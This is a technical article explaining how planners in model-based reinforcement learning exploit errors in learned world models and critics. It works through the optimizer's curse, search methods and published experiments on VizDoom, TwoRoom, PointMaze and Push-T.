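# How planners exploit the errors of a learned critic inside a world model

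## How an agent plans with a learned world model and a learned critic

In reinforcement learning, a program called the agent learns to choose actions that earn a high total of a numerical signal called the reward. A model-based agent also learns a world model, a neural network that predicts what will follow from an action, and uses it to compare possible courses of action before taking any of them. Many such agents also have a critic, another network that estimates how much reward will come after the last predicted step. A planner then searches for the actions with the best predicted result. Because both networks contain errors, the planner can choose actions that score well only because of those errors and then do poorly in the real environment. Researchers call this model exploitation.

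### A controller trained inside a learned game

Ha and Schmidhuber (2018) gave an early demonstration in *World Models*, using the Take Cover scenario of VizDoom, a research platform built on the shooter game Doom. Monsters on the far side of a room shoot fireballs at the player, and the score is the number of time steps the player survives, up to 2,100 (about a minute). An average score above 750 over 100 consecutive games counts as solving the scenario.

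Ha and Schmidhuber recorded 10,000 games of random play and used the recordings to train two networks. The first compresses each video frame into a vector of 64 numbers. The second uses the current vector, the action and a memory of earlier steps to predict the next vector and whether the player dies. Together the networks imitate the game. An evolutionary algorithm then trained a small controller of 1,088 parameters inside this imitation, favouring the variants that survived longest. The conference version, *Recurrent World Models Facilitate Policy Evolution* (Ha and Schmidhuber, 2018), adds that no controller trained on the real game.

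In some runs of the first experiments, the controller moved in a way that kept the monsters from ever firing. When a fireball did begin to form, the controller could make it vanish by moving a certain way, which doesn't work in Doom itself. Ha and Schmidhuber point out that their controller also took the predictive network's hidden state as an input, roughly like giving a player access to the game engine's memory, and that this made flaws easier to find.

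Their remedy was to make the imitation random. The predictive network outputs a probability distribution over next vectors, a mixture of several bell curves, and the imitation draws the next vector from it at every step. A setting called the temperature controls how widely the draws scatter. Ha and Schmidhuber trained controllers at five temperatures and tested each over 100 real games. The figures after the ± sign give the spread.

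| Temperature | Score in the learned game | Score in the real game |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 2086 ± 140 | 193 ± 58 |
| 0.50 | 2060 ± 277 | 196 ± 50 |
| 1.00 | 1145 ± 690 | 868 ± 511 |
| 1.15 | 918 ± 546 | 1092 ± 556 |
| 1.30 | 732 ± 269 | 753 ± 139 |
| Random play | – | 210 ± 108 |
| Best leaderboard entry at the time | – | 820 ± 58 |

At a temperature of 0.10, the controller played almost perfectly in the learned model but worse than random in the real game. Ha and Schmidhuber explain that samples at this temperature never come from the part of the mixture in which a monster fires, so no fireballs appear whatever the controller does. The model is therefore wrong everywhere, and the controller has nothing to learn. The case in which existing fireballs vanish is a clearer example of exploitation, because the controller had to move in a particular way to cause the error.

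Higher temperatures helped because they brought the fireballs back and made the predictions vary from run to run. Tricks that depended on one exact chain of predictions stopped working, while dodging still worked. The learned game became harder than the real one, and at a temperature of 1.15 the controller survived longer in the real game than in the learned one. At 1.30 the learned game was so erratic that the controller learned less, though its results also varied less.

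The table also shows that the score in the learned game is a poor guide to the real score. The learned game's score falls steadily as the temperature rises, while the real score peaks at 1.15. A developer who could see only the learned game's scores would have picked 0.10, which had the lowest real score of the five settings.

This agent had no critic, and its score was how long it survived inside the learned world model. Many later agents add a critic's estimate of future reward to the score, so the search can exploit errors in the critic as well as in the world model.

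### The parts and the score

In their survey, Zidan, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *World Models*, define a world model as a system that gives the probability of the next state, observation and reward, given the present state and an action. In a latent world model the state is a compressed vector, called a latent. TD-MPC, an agent for simulated robots that Hansen, Wang and Su (2022), in *Temporal Difference Learning for Model Predictive Control*, introduced, has the usual parts:

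- The encoder turns a real observation, such as a camera image, into an encoded latent.
- The latent dynamics network takes a latent and an action and returns the next latent. Its output is an imagined latent, because no observation stands behind it. Applying the network again and again to its own output produces a rollout.
- The reward predictor estimates the reward of a single step from a latent and an action.
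- The critic estimates the total reward still to come.
- The planner proposes sequences of actions and looks for the one with the best score.

TD-MPC also has a policy network, which suggests an action for a given latent without any search. The planner's score for a sequence of actions is

$$G = \sum_{t=0}^{H-1} \gamma^t\, r(z_t, a_t) + \gamma^H V(z_H).$$

Here $t$ counts steps from the present, $a_t$ is the planned action for step $t$, and the horizon $H$ is the number of imagined steps. The latent $z_0$ encodes the current observation, and $z_1$ to $z_H$ are imagined latents. The reward predictor is $r$, and the critic is $V$. The discount factor $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. Hansen and colleagues use a critic that also takes an action as input, so their score ends in $Q(z_H, a_H)$ instead of $V(z_H)$.

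Planners use a critic because long rollouts take a lot of computation and accumulate prediction errors, while a short rollout without a critic ignores everything after its last step. The critic can contribute most of the score. With a horizon of five steps, as in TD-MPC, a discount factor of 0.99, and a reward of 1 at every step forever, the true value is 100. The five predicted rewards contribute 4.9 of this and the critic contributes 95.1. A 10 per cent error in the critic therefore shifts the score by about twice the total contribution of the five predicted rewards.

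Some agents work towards a goal image and have no reward predictor. *Supervise What Decides Success* (2026) describes the common arrangement, in which the encoder turns the goal image into a latent $z_g$ and the planner ranks plans only by the squared distance $\|z_H - z_g\|^2$, looking for the actions that minimise it. This distance can mislead even when the world model makes no mistakes. Sommer and Schilling (2026), in *Reinforced Planning with Latent World Models*, prove that two equally exact models can differ in which of two goals is nearer, provided the goals lie in different directions from the current latent. Stretching the latent space along an axis, and adjusting the encoder and the dynamics to match, changes the distances but keeps every prediction correct.

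In TwoRoom, a small navigation task, the agent has to pass through a doorway to reach the other room, so a spot just across the wall is near in space but many steps away. In one experiment on this task, the planner minimised a learned critic's estimate of the number of steps left instead of distance. On the 100-step version, this raised a standard planner's success rate from 13.3 to 73.0 per cent with one world model, LeWorldModel, but lowered it slightly with another, PLDM, from 52.0 to 49.3 per cent.

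### How the critic learns

Most critics learn by temporal-difference learning. The method takes one step from the data, consisting of a latent $z$, the reward $r$ that followed and the next latent $z'$, and forms the target

$$y = r + \gamma V(z').$$

Training then moves $V(z)$ towards $y$ by reducing the squared difference between them. For example, if the critic values $z$ at 10 and $z'$ at 12, with a reward of 1 and a discount factor of 0.99, the target is $1 + 0.99 \times 12 = 12.88$, so the estimate for $z$ goes up. This technique is called bootstrapping because the target itself contains one of the critic's estimates. Over many updates, information about a reward spreads backwards from the state where it occurs to the states that lead there, and errors spread in the same way. To make training more stable, Hansen and colleagues compute the target with a slow-moving average of the critic's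 past parameters and use the policy network to choose the action in the next state.

The true values satisfy this relation exactly, on average over what can happen next. Levine, Kumar and colleagues explain in *Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2020) that repeating the exact update converges to these values. This guarantee assumes that the update reaches every state. A network trained on a limited dataset receives targets only for what the dataset contains and extrapolates everywhere else, including at the ends of the rollouts that the planner uses it to score.

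Early in training, the critic's estimates are close to arbitrary, and an agent that plans with them will choose actions based on noise. To guard against this, *Vision-Language Agents Can Learn in Their Own Latent Worlds* (2026) first trains the critic on real experience while keeping the policy and world model fixed. The training targets sum several real rewards before adding the critic's own estimate. The critic guides learning in imagination only after this stage. Hansen and colleagues instead start with a horizon of one step and lengthen it as the world model improves.

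### Searching for the best score

The cross-entropy method is among the most common planners and the easiest to follow. *LeWorldModel* (2026), which introduces the world model of that name, gives typical settings, and *Closing the Train-Test Gap in World Models for Gradient-Based Planning* (2025) sets out the procedure line by line. Before the search starts, the encoder processes the current observation and, if there is one, the goal image. One round then runs as follows:

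1. Draw 300 action sequences from a bell curve. In the first round its mean is 0 and its standard deviation 1 for every action.
2. Run each sequence through the world model, step by step, to its last imagined latent.
3. Compute the score of each sequence.
4. Keep the 30 sequences with the best scores, the "elites", and discard the other 270.
5. Set the mean and the spread of the bell curve to those of the elites.

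The next round draws from the new curve. After 30 rounds, the planner returns the mean as its plan, having used 9,000 rollouts for one decision. Each round samples more densely around the sequences that scored well. The planner doesn't check why they scored well, so a sequence that ranks high because of an error stays among the elites and pulls later samples toward it. With hundreds of candidates per round, the best score is also more likely than a typical one to be inflated by an error.

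Many agents carry out only the first action of the plan, observe the result and search again, which is called model predictive control. TD-MPC does this and initializes each new search with the previous plan shifted by one step. Frequent replanning limits the damage from a wrong prediction because each search starts from a fresh observation. It helps much less when the critic overrates some region, because every new search uses the same critic.

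TD-MPC plans with a variant of model predictive path integral control (MPPI), a close relative of the cross-entropy method. The cross-entropy method gives all elites equal weight, but MPPI weights each by an exponential function of its score, so the best count most. Hansen and colleagues sample 512 sequences per round, add a few from the policy network, and fit the next distribution to the top 64, usually for six rounds.

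A gradient planner calculates how a small change in each action would change the score and adjusts the plan accordingly, instead of sampling many plans. It can do this because the world model and critic are differentiable. The plan therefore depends on the slopes of the learned networks as well as their values. In Sommer and Schilling's comparison, a gradient planner used 3,000 rollouts per decision and the cross-entropy method used 9,000. Their own planner, RP1, used nine. RP1 is a network that has learned to revise a plan using the critic's value and gradient. On the long TwoRoom task with PLDM, the cross-entropy method reached 49.3 per cent with the learned critic, and RP1 reached 94.0 per cent with the same critic. A poor result can therefore come from the search procedure rather than the critic.

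DeepMind's game-playing system MuZero uses tree search, which builds a tree of possible actions and explores the promising branches further. Tree search needs a finite list of actions at each step, which suits board games but is impractical for a complicated robot. The simulated dog in the TD-MPC experiments has a 38-dimensional action, so even three settings per dimension would give more than $10^{18}$ combinations at every step.

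Agents in the Dreamer family move the search into training. They have largely the same parts, which *Gradient-based Planning with World Models* (2023) lists as models for representation, transition, reward, value and action. The action model, or actor, is trained on imagined rollouts until it picks actions that score well. When the agent is running, the actor chooses actions directly, without searching. Ha and Schmidhuber's controller worked the same way, but without a critic. This does not protect against exploitation, because training pushes the actor towards high imagined scores just as a search pushes a plan, and any errors the actor learns become part of the policy.

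### Offline data and the D4RL benchmark

How long an error persists depends on whether the agent learns online or offline. Levine and colleagues describe online learning as a loop in which the agent acts with its latest policy, records what happens and learns from the recordings. If the agent acts on a mistaken plan, it records the real outcome and can learn from it. In offline learning, the agent trains on a fixed dataset collected beforehand and does not interact with the environment until training is over, so it can prefer the same mistaken plan throughout training.

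Most measurements of offline methods use D4RL (Fu, Nachum and colleagues, 2020), a collection of datasets and matching simulators. A method trains only on a dataset, typically about a million recorded steps, and the finished policy is then tested in the simulator. The best-known tasks involve three simulated walkers and runners, HalfCheetah, Hopper and Walker2d, each with several datasets. The "random" dataset comes from an untrained policy and the "medium" dataset from a partly trained one. "Medium-replay" contains everything the agent recorded while training to the medium level, and "medium-expert" mixes expert with weaker behaviour. In AntMaze, a harder task, a four-legged robot earns a reward only when it reaches a goal in a maze, and a successful method has to join pieces of different recorded journeys.

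Because raw rewards differ so much between tasks, Fu and colleagues convert them:

$$\text{normalised score} = 100 \times \frac{\text{score} - \text{random score}}{\text{expert score} - \text{random score}}.$$

Normalised scores put a random policy at 0 and the reference expert at 100. On HalfCheetah, the random policy gets a return of about −280 and the expert gets 12,135. Conservative Q-learning, which lowers the critic's estimates for actions outside the data, got a return of 5,232 from the medium dataset, a normalised score of 44.4.

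Scores can fall below 0 or above 100. Soft actor-critic, a standard method without a world model, sets the expert score of 100 on HalfCheetah when it is trained online. When it was trained offline on the medium dataset, it scored −4.3, worse than random actions, while imitating the dataset scored 36.1. Offline learning can therefore fail badly even without a world model.

D4RL scores are an imperfect way to compare methods. Fu and colleagues warn that researchers often tune their methods through repeated trials in the simulator, which a truly offline user could not do, and that this makes the results look too good. The easier tasks also no longer separate strong methods. According to *What Does Flow Matching Bring To TD Learning?* (2026), the standard D4RL tasks have been saturated since 2024, and those in the newer OGBench suite are generally harder. *A Survey of Flow Matching in Reinforcement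 Learning* (2026) still calls D4RL the standard suite for offline continuous control.

### Three ways for a score to be wrong

Apart from errors in the predicted rewards, a plan's score can be too good for three reasons. A version of the two-room task shows how they differ. Suppose the agent stands in the left room, against the dividing wall. The goal is just behind the wall, but the route through the door takes 40 steps. The critic estimates the number of steps left to the goal.

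*The model predicts the wrong future.* For the action "move right", the world model returns the latent of the spot on the far side of the wall. The critic correctly estimates that this spot is one step from the goal. In reality, the agent bumps into the wall and is still 40 steps away.

*The critic misjudges a real but unfamiliar state.* Suppose the dataset contains no visits to one corner of the left room, and the world model correctly predicts that a plan will end there. The critic has never trained on this corner, so it extrapolates from similar-looking places on the goal side. It estimates 3 steps to the goal when the true number is 40, and even a perfect world model would not correct this error.

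*The critic gives the wrong value to an imagined latent that matches no real observation.* After several imagined steps, the dynamics network returns a vector halfway between the latents for the left and right sides of the wall. No camera image would produce this vector, since the agent cannot stand inside the wall. The critic still returns a value for it, say 2. Exploring the two rooms further would not add the vector to the dataset.

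If the agent carries out the plan, one can measure part of this separation. Let $z_H$ be the imagined latent at the end of the plan, $e_H$ the encoded latent of what the agent really observes there, and $v$ the true value of that real state. The critic's total error is then

$$V(z_H) - v = \big[V(z_H) - V(e_H)\big] + \big[V(e_H) - v\big].$$

The second bracket contains the critic's error on a real state. In the unfamiliar corner example, the imagined and encoded latents agree, so the first bracket is zero and the second is 3 − 40 = −37. In the wrong prediction example, the second bracket is zero if the critic is accurate at the wall, and the first is 1 − 40 = −39. An imagined latent with no real counterpart also affects the first bracket. To distinguish this case from an ordinary wrong prediction, one has to check whether any real observation has an encoding close to $z_H$. The two brackets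 can also have opposite signs and cancel, so the total can be near zero despite two errors.

An imagined latent with no real counterpart can be harmless. *VPFlow* (2026) presents a world model whose training target is the critic's value. The critic's estimate for an imagined latent has to be right, but the latent need not resemble what the encoder would produce. In tests on a visual version of AntMaze, the agent could still reach the goal when imagined latents drifted away from those of real trajectories, so latent prediction error did not reliably indicate whether planning would succeed. This fits the formula above, which includes the difference between the values of $z_H$ and $e_H$ but not the distance between them. But the result depends on training the model for this purpose. Training a model only to predict the next latent does not ensure that the critic's estimates are right for latents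 the encoder never produces.

The planner's score does not distinguish between these cases. *Latent Energy Action Planning with World Models* (2026) notes that minimising the distance to a goal latent does not require the actions, or the imagined latents they lead to, to stay within the range of the training data. A planner can therefore return an action sequence that scores better than the recorded behaviour only because errors in the learned models happen to improve its score.

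## Why search selects the errors in its own score

A learned score is too high for some plans and too low for others. The planner carries out the plan with the best score, and an error in a plan's favour makes that plan more likely to come first. On average, therefore, the score overstates the value of the chosen plan, even if its errors would largely cancel over many plans picked at random.

### The optimizer's curse

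Smith and Winkler (2006), in *The Optimizer's Curse*, described this effect in business decisions, where analysts estimate the value of several options and a manager takes the one with the highest estimate. The argument applies to any choice among uncertain estimates. Let $v_i$ be the true value of plan $i$ and $\tilde v_i$ its estimated value. Assume that the estimates are unbiased, so that $\tilde v_i$ would average out at $v_i$ if one could repeat the estimate many times. Let $a$ be the plan with the highest estimate and $b$ the plan that is truly best. Ben-Haim (2019), in *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse*, gives a short proof:

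$$\tilde v_a - v_a \;\ge\; \tilde v_a - v_b \;\ge\; \tilde v_b - v_b.$$

The left inequality holds because no plan has a higher true value than $b$, and the right one because no plan has a higher estimate than $a$. The last term averages zero because the estimate for $b$ is unbiased. The first term, the overestimate for the chosen plan, therefore cannot average below zero. Its average is above zero if errors sometimes determine which plan ranks first.

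To see how large the overestimate can be, suppose that every plan is truly worth 10 and that the errors are independent and normally distributed with a standard deviation of 2. About two thirds of the scores then lie between 8 and 12. The chance that any one plan scores above 15 is only 0.6 per cent, but the chance that at least one of 100 plans does so is 46 per cent. On average, the highest of $n$ scores is

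$$10 + 2\,m_n,$$

where $m_n$ is the expected maximum of $n$ draws from a standard normal distribution. This is 0.85 for three draws, 1.54 for ten, 2.51 for 100 and 3.85 for 10,000. The best of 100 plans therefore scores about 15.0 and the best of 10,000 about 17.7, though both are still worth 10. The planner in this example gains nothing by searching, and the more it searches, the better its plan appears.

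The overestimate shrinks when the options differ more in true value, because errors are then less likely to determine which option is chosen. Smith and Winkler simulated three options with true values of $-\Delta$, 0 and $\Delta$ and errors with a standard deviation of 1. Their *Correction to "The Optimizer's Curse"* (2007), which replaces faulty figures in the original paper, gives an average overestimate of 0.85 for $\Delta = 0$, 0.54 for $\Delta = 1$ and 0.21 for $\Delta = 2$.

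### How much of the gain is real

Suppose now that the true values of the plans also follow a normal distribution, with mean 10 and standard deviation $\tau$, and that the errors have standard deviation $\sigma$. The scores then have variance $\tau^2 + \sigma^2$. If a plan scores $s$, its expected true value is

$$10 + \frac{\tau^2}{\tau^2 + \sigma^2}\,(s - 10).$$

The fraction is the share of the apparent gain that is real. With $\sigma$ still at 2, the best-scoring plan does as follows:

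| Spread of true values ($\tau$) | Real share of the gain | Candidates | Best score | True value of that plan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 100 | 15.0 | 10.0 |
| 0 | 0 | 10,000 | 17.7 | 10.0 |
| 1 | 1/5 | 100 | 15.6 | 11.1 |
| 1 | 1/5 | 10,000 | 18.6 | 11.7 |
| 2 | 1/2 | 100 | 17.1 | 13.5 |
| 2 | 1/2 | 10,000 | 20.9 | 15.4 |

When the true values vary as much as the errors, increasing the number of candidates from 100 to 10,000 raises the true value of the chosen plan from 13.5 to 15.4 and the overestimate by about half. So an inflated score does not mean that the planner chose badly. As long as all scores are equally reliable, the plan with the highest score also has the highest expected true value.

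Smith and Winkler's remedy is to use Bayes' rule to combine each estimate with a prior expectation about values, then choose by the result. As the formula above shows, this pulls high estimates back towards the average. If all estimates are equally reliable, they shrink by the same factor and the ranking stays the same. The ranking changes when some estimates are less reliable than others. A reader's comment on *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It*, an online introduction to the subject, gives an example with ten boxes of gold coins. One label reads 50 and is exact. The other nine labels contain a random error of up to 19 coins either way, and the highest of them reads 60. Each of those nine boxes actually holds 45 coins, so anyone who chose the box with the highest label would get five fewer coins than from the box with the exact label.

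A planner faces the same situation because a learned score is usually less reliable for plans unlike the training data. Suppose 9,900 familiar plans have score errors with a standard deviation of 1, 100 unfamiliar plans have score errors with a standard deviation of 4, and every plan has a true value of 10. The highest score is about 13.8 among the familiar plans and about 20.0 among the unfamiliar ones, so the planner almost always picks from the unfamiliar 1 per cent. Even if the unfamiliar plans had a true value of only 5, their highest score would be about 15.0 and the planner would usually pick one of them.

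The effect of search also depends on how often very large errors occur. Normal errors have thin tails. An error of more than two standard deviations in the plan's favour occurs about once in 44 plans, and one of more than four about once in 32,000. With heavy-tailed errors, the chance of an error falls much more slowly as its size grows. If the chance of an error above $x$ falls as $1/x^2$, going from 100 candidates to 10,000 makes the largest error about ten times as large. With normal errors it grows only by about half. When the errors have heavy tails and the true values do not, the largest error eventually outweighs every real difference between plans, and the planner chooses the plan with that error. If errors are also unrelated to true values, more search improves the chosen plan at first, but eventually that plan is no better on average than one picked at random.

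Rare faults can have a similar effect. Suppose the true values have a standard deviation of 2 and every score is exact except for one plan in 1,000, which scores 20 points too high. The best-scoring of 100 plans is worth 14.5 on average, but the best-scoring of 1,000 is worth only 12.7, because the larger search will probably include a faulty score.

### Errors that stay in place

The calculations so far treat each error as a fresh random draw, but a trained network returns the same value for the same input every time. If the errors were fresh draws, a planner could remove the inflation by scoring the winning plan again, since the second estimate of a plan worth 10 would average 10. With a trained network, rescoring the plan reproduces the error. These systematic errors commonly arise where the network extrapolates beyond its training data, and a search can find them again at the next step,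 in the next episode, or with different random samples.

Neighbouring plans also tend to share such errors, which can either reduce or worsen the problem. Smith and Winkler point out that positive correlation between errors reduces the optimizer's curse. In a simple case, an analyst compares two equally good options and is equally likely to rate each one too high or too low. If the errors are independent, at least one estimate is too high 75 per cent of the time. If they always agree, this happens only half the time, and the chosen estimate is right on average. Similarly, a critic that overrates every state by 5 does not affect the planner's choice. But when a critic overrates only one region, the shared error helps the search get there, because a few samples that land in the region pull later rounds towards it. A gradient planner can follow the slope of the error directly.

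A systematic error can hurt performance even in a very small search. Hamrick, Friesen and colleagues (2021), in *On the role of planning in model-based deep reinforcement learning*, tested this with MuZero, whose tree search normally concentrates on actions to which a learned policy assigns high probability. They replaced it with breadth-first search, which tries every action in turn. Performance collapsed with any amount of breadth-first search, even when they also replaced the learned model with the real simulator, so that the value network was the only learned part the search relied on. In Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle with five possible actions, five steps of search are enough to try each action once, after which the agent takes the one with the highest value. This agent did much worse than one that followed the policy without searching.

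With only five candidates, random errors would inflate the best score by little more than one standard deviation. Hamrick and colleagues suggest that the value network makes larger errors for actions the policy rarely takes, and breadth-first search considers all of these actions. They expect the same problem in any planner that relies on a value function without a policy to guide the search, at least where rewards are sparse.

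### Carrying out the plans that a planner rejects

Measuring how well a score selects plans requires carrying out the rejected plans too. Zhang and Li (2026), in *Do Latent World Models Really Select the Right Actions?*, did this in simulation for two published world models, JEPA-WM and DINO-WM. The models share a pretrained image encoder but use different networks to predict the next latent. Their planners score a plan by its latent distance to a goal image and do not use a learned value, so the results concern errors in the predictions and in the distance, and apply to critics only by analogy.

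The experiment covered four tasks. In PointMaze, the agent pushes a ball through a U-shaped maze. Wall resembles the two-room task, with a single door between the rooms. In Push-T, a round pusher must move a T-shaped block to a given position and angle. In the fourth task, from the MetaWorld collection, a robot arm reaches for a point beyond a wall. For each task, Zhang and Li ran 144 episodes with a small cross-entropy search of five rounds, each with 64 action sequences. They executed every sequence from the first and last rounds of each episode's first search, all from the same starting state. The true cost $J$ of a sequence is its final distance from the goal divided by the largest distance that still counts as success, so a sequence succeeds if $J$ is below 1.

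They then compared the top-scored sequence with the others in its round, using a measure they call normalised regret:

$$\text{NR} = \frac{\sum_i \left(J_i^{\text{top-scored}} - J_i^{\text{best}}\right)}{\sum_i \left(J_i^{\text{average}} - J_i^{\text{best}}\right)}.$$

The numerator sums, over episodes, how much higher the true cost of the top-scored sequence is than that of the best one available. The denominator sums the same difference for a random pick, on average. If, in a single episode, the best sequence has a true cost of 0.5, the average is 2.5 and the top-scored sequence has 1.3, the normalised regret is (1.3 − 0.5) / (2.5 − 0.5) = 0.4. A value of 0 means the top-scored sequence is always the best, and 1 means choosing by score does no better than choosing at random.

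| Task | Model | First round | Last round | Last round, scored on the real outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PointMaze | JEPA-WM | 0.39 | 0.61 | 0.06 |
| PointMaze | DINO-WM | 0.35 | 0.59 | 0.08 |
| Push-T | JEPA-WM | 0.31 | 0.58 | 0.53 |
| Push-T | DINO-WM | 0.34 | 0.57 | 0.51 |
| Wall | JEPA-WM | 0.37 | 0.38 | 0.25 |
| Wall | DINO-WM | 0.49 | 0.50 | 0.42 |
| MetaWorld | JEPA-WM | 0.34 | 0.94 | 0.83 |

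On PointMaze and Push-T, the score does clearly better than chance in the first round but loses much of this advantage by the last. Zhang and Li explain that the sequences in the last round have all passed several selections by the same score, so they resemble one another and differ in the ways the score captures least well. In one PointMaze search, the top-scored sequence ended at a latent distance of 0.614 from the goal and missed it, while another at 0.627 succeeded.

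Normalised regret can rise even when the plans improve, because it compares sequences only with others from the same round. Later rounds did produce better sequences. On PointMaze with JEPA-WM, about 10 per cent of sequences in the first round reached the goal, compared with 34 per cent in the last.

The last column of the table comes from a control that bypasses the predictor. For each sequence, Zhang and Li encoded the image of the state it actually reached and measured its latent distance to the goal. This separates prediction errors from errors in the score, as the two brackets in the previous section's formula do, but with distance in place of a critic. On PointMaze the regret almost disappears, so wrong predictions caused most of it. On Push-T the regret hardly changes, so even a perfect world model would leave the planner with a poor ranking, because the latent distance does not reflect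 how close the block is to its target.

On MetaWorld, the score did not reliably distinguish the final candidates, and none of them reached the goal within the horizon. Zhang and Li also tried action sequences from the recorded dataset. In 26 per cent of episodes at least one sequence succeeded, but the top-scored one never did, and the normalised regret was 1.99, much worse than chance. They tested only one model on this task, and only with the small search.

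### Why a wider search still helps

The published planners use a much larger search, with 30 rounds of 300 sequences. Zhang and Li compared both search sizes on three tasks, and also compared planning once per episode with replanning after every five steps. The planner executes the average of the elites, which may differ from every sequence it scored. When the agent planned only once, Zhang and Li also executed all the sequences in the final round. The table gives the results for JEPA-WM as percentages of the 144 episodes.

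| Task | Sequences per search | Some final candidate succeeds | Top-scored one succeeds | Random one succeeds | Success, planning once | Success, replanning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PointMaze | 320 | 90.3 | 56.2 | 34.0 | 61.8 | 89.6 |
| PointMaze | 9,000 | 91.7 | 75.7 | 76.9 | 77.1 | 91.0 |
| Push-T | 320 | 26.4 | 18.1 | 1.8 | 12.5 | 36.1 |
| Push-T | 9,000 | 68.8 | 66.7 | 66.7 | 67.4 | 68.1 |
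| Wall | 320 | 36.1 | 29.9 | 3.9 | 27.1 | 54.9 |
| Wall | 9,000 | 84.0 | 74.3 | 71.7 | 73.6 | 87.5 |

After a small search, the top-scored candidate succeeds far more often than a random one, though on PointMaze it still fails in more than a third of the cases where a successful candidate was available. After a large search, the two succeed about equally often, with a difference between −1.2 and +2.6 percentage points across both models. In 16 per cent of all PointMaze episodes, the top-scored candidate fails even though the final round contains a successful one.

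Yet the large search, using the same score, raises the success rate of a single plan on Push-T from 12.5 to 67.4 per cent. This is strong evidence against the idea that more search mainly finds more errors. DINO-WM's success rate rises similarly, from 16.7 to 61.8 per cent.

Both findings can hold because a score that separates very different plans well may still rank similar plans badly. In the early rounds the plans differ widely, and much of the difference between their scores is real, so keeping the highest-scoring plans moves the next round towards better ones. As the candidates become more alike, the spread of their true values shrinks, and the real share of the gain shrinks too unless the errors shrink equally fast. In the worked example, where the errors have a standard deviation of 2, the share is one half when the true values also have a standard deviation of 2, but only 6 per cent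 when theirs is 0.5. By the end, all the candidates may be good plans, while the score is almost useless for picking the best one. A high success rate therefore does not show that the score is reliable for choosing among similar plans.

Replanning raised success at both search sizes, but it also increased the total amount of search, because the planner searched six times per episode instead of once. The new observations clearly matter on PointMaze, where replanning with small searches scored at most 1,920 sequences per episode and succeeded more often than one large search that scored 9,000. On Push-T, however, when Zhang and Li gave a single search the same total of 1,920 sequences, it succeeded in 48.6 per cent of episodes, compared with 36.1 per cent with replanning.

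This fits the result of the control that bypassed the predictor. On PointMaze, the main errors are in the predictions, and replanning corrects them with fresh observations. On Push-T, the main error is in the distance, so it recurs in every new search, as an error in a critic would.

Zhang and Li also tried to repair the score on PointMaze. They trained a network to estimate how many steps apart two states are, similar to the learned cost that helped in TwoRoom. On a fixed set of candidates, the network cut the regret of the top-scored candidate from 2.64 to 1.33, but using it in the planner lowered the success rate. The original method succeeded in 33 of 48 episodes, compared with 28 when the new network only re-ranked the planner's candidates and 21 when it guided the whole search.

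Much of this drop may come from a mismatch between what the new network estimated and what the task rewarded, although a search that exploited the network's errors would also be expected to produce a drop like this. In 28 cases across these two uses, the original method succeeded and the new network failed. In 25 of them, the plan chosen with the new network ended closer to the goal state if one also counts the ball's velocity, which the success test ignores.

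### Planning with the true dynamics

Errors in the world model do not seem to be the main obstacle, since most failures remained in two tests with a perfect world model. Gao, Han and colleagues (2026), in *IMWM*, replaced the dynamics network of LeWorldModel with the real simulator. They kept the encoder, the distance to the goal latent and the search of 30 rounds of 300 sequences. Perfect predictions did not help on Two-Room, where the success rate went from 87.7 to 85.5 per cent. On OGBench-Cube, where a robot moves a block to a target, the rate rose from 66.2 to 76.8 per cent.

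Gao and colleagues then looked at the failed episodes. In 86 of 87 failures on Two-Room and 127 of 139 on OGBench-Cube, neither of the two logged searches included a candidate sequence that would have reached the goal. When successful candidates were present, they made up over 90 per cent of the group, and one of them nearly always had the best score. Gao and colleagues conclude that the bottleneck was the search's failure to generate good plans.

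They support this with a mathematical bound. Imagine that a plan consists of $m$ numbers between 0 and 1, that it succeeds only within a distance $\varepsilon$ of some unknown target, and that the score gives no hint until a candidate lands there. After $n$ tries, the chance of success is at most

$$(n+1)\,c_m\,\varepsilon^m,$$

where $c_m$ is the volume of a ball of radius 1 in $m$ dimensions. With ten numbers per plan, a radius of 0.1 and 9,000 tries, this is about two in a million, however good the world model is. The bound describes a worst case. Real scores usually vary gradually, and this lets the cross-entropy method improve from round to round.

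But a gradual score can also mislead the search. In nearly all the failed searches, none of the final candidates succeeded, while in the successful searches most did. This suggests that each search had settled in one region. In Two-Room, a latent distance that makes the far side of the wall look close could draw every candidate to the wall. The simulator would correctly predict that these plans end there, but the distance would still rank them highly. The experiment rules out the dynamics network as the main cause of the remaining failures, but it does not rule out the score.

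Where the search started made a large difference. Gao and colleagues sampled the first round around an action sequence from a similar recorded demonstration, using the learned world model and the ordinary distance. This raised success from 87.7 to 98.2 per cent on Two-Room and from 66.2 to 88.3 per cent on OGBench-Cube, but lowered it from 83.2 to 64.8 per cent on Reacher, a task with a jointed arm. They left Push-T out of the test with true dynamics because their simulator could not reliably restore its physical state.

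### How much search is enough

Hamrick and colleagues found in 2021 that additional search brings small gains and sometimes losses. They trained MuZero agents with 10 to 150 simulations per decision, depending on the task, and then tested most of them with up to 625. At its usual setting, search improved performance by 7.4 percentage points over the learned policy alone. With 625 simulations, the median result was 4.7 points lower than at the usual setting, and the researchers suggested that model errors may have built up. Planning with the real simulator instead of the learned model gave a median gain of only about 2 points.

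In experiments with Minipacman, a simplified Pac-Man, Hamrick and colleagues found that the amount of search an agent could use before its performance fell depended on the quality of the model. In mazes the agent had not seen before, performance with the learned model dropped sharply beyond 125 simulations, while with the real simulator it began to fall only at 3,125. Because the simulator makes no prediction errors, they attribute this later decline to errors in the value function and the policy.

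Studies from 2026 found similar results for planners that use latent distance. *EpicWorldModel* (Feng, Ost and colleagues, 2026) tested LeWorldModel with 300 to 6,000 candidates per round in large mazes that the agent could only partly see. In PointMaze, success rose from 64 to 74 per cent at 1,500 candidates and then stopped rising. In AntMaze, it stayed between 24 and 26.5 per cent. In a simulated kitchen where a robot had to navigate to a fridge, tripling the number of candidates raised success from 60 to 93 per cent when the robot started half a metre away. When it started 1.26 metres away, success fell from 53 to 40 per cent, though this could be chance because each setting had at most 15 episodes. The fridge was often out of view at the longer distances, and extra candidates cannot add information missing from the observation.

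*How Much Planning Is Enough?* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) measures how far the search can be cut without losing success. Depending on the model and the task, the planner needed between 3.3 and 80 per cent of the usual 9,000 sequences. LeWorldModel needed 80 per cent on Reacher but only 13.3 per cent on the cube task, where it succeeded in 74 per cent of episodes, against 71 per cent with the full search. Smaller searches sometimes did worse. With Fast-LeWM, a faster variant of LeWorldModel, success on Push-T fell from 95 to 89 per cent when the search was cut to about a quarter of its usual size.

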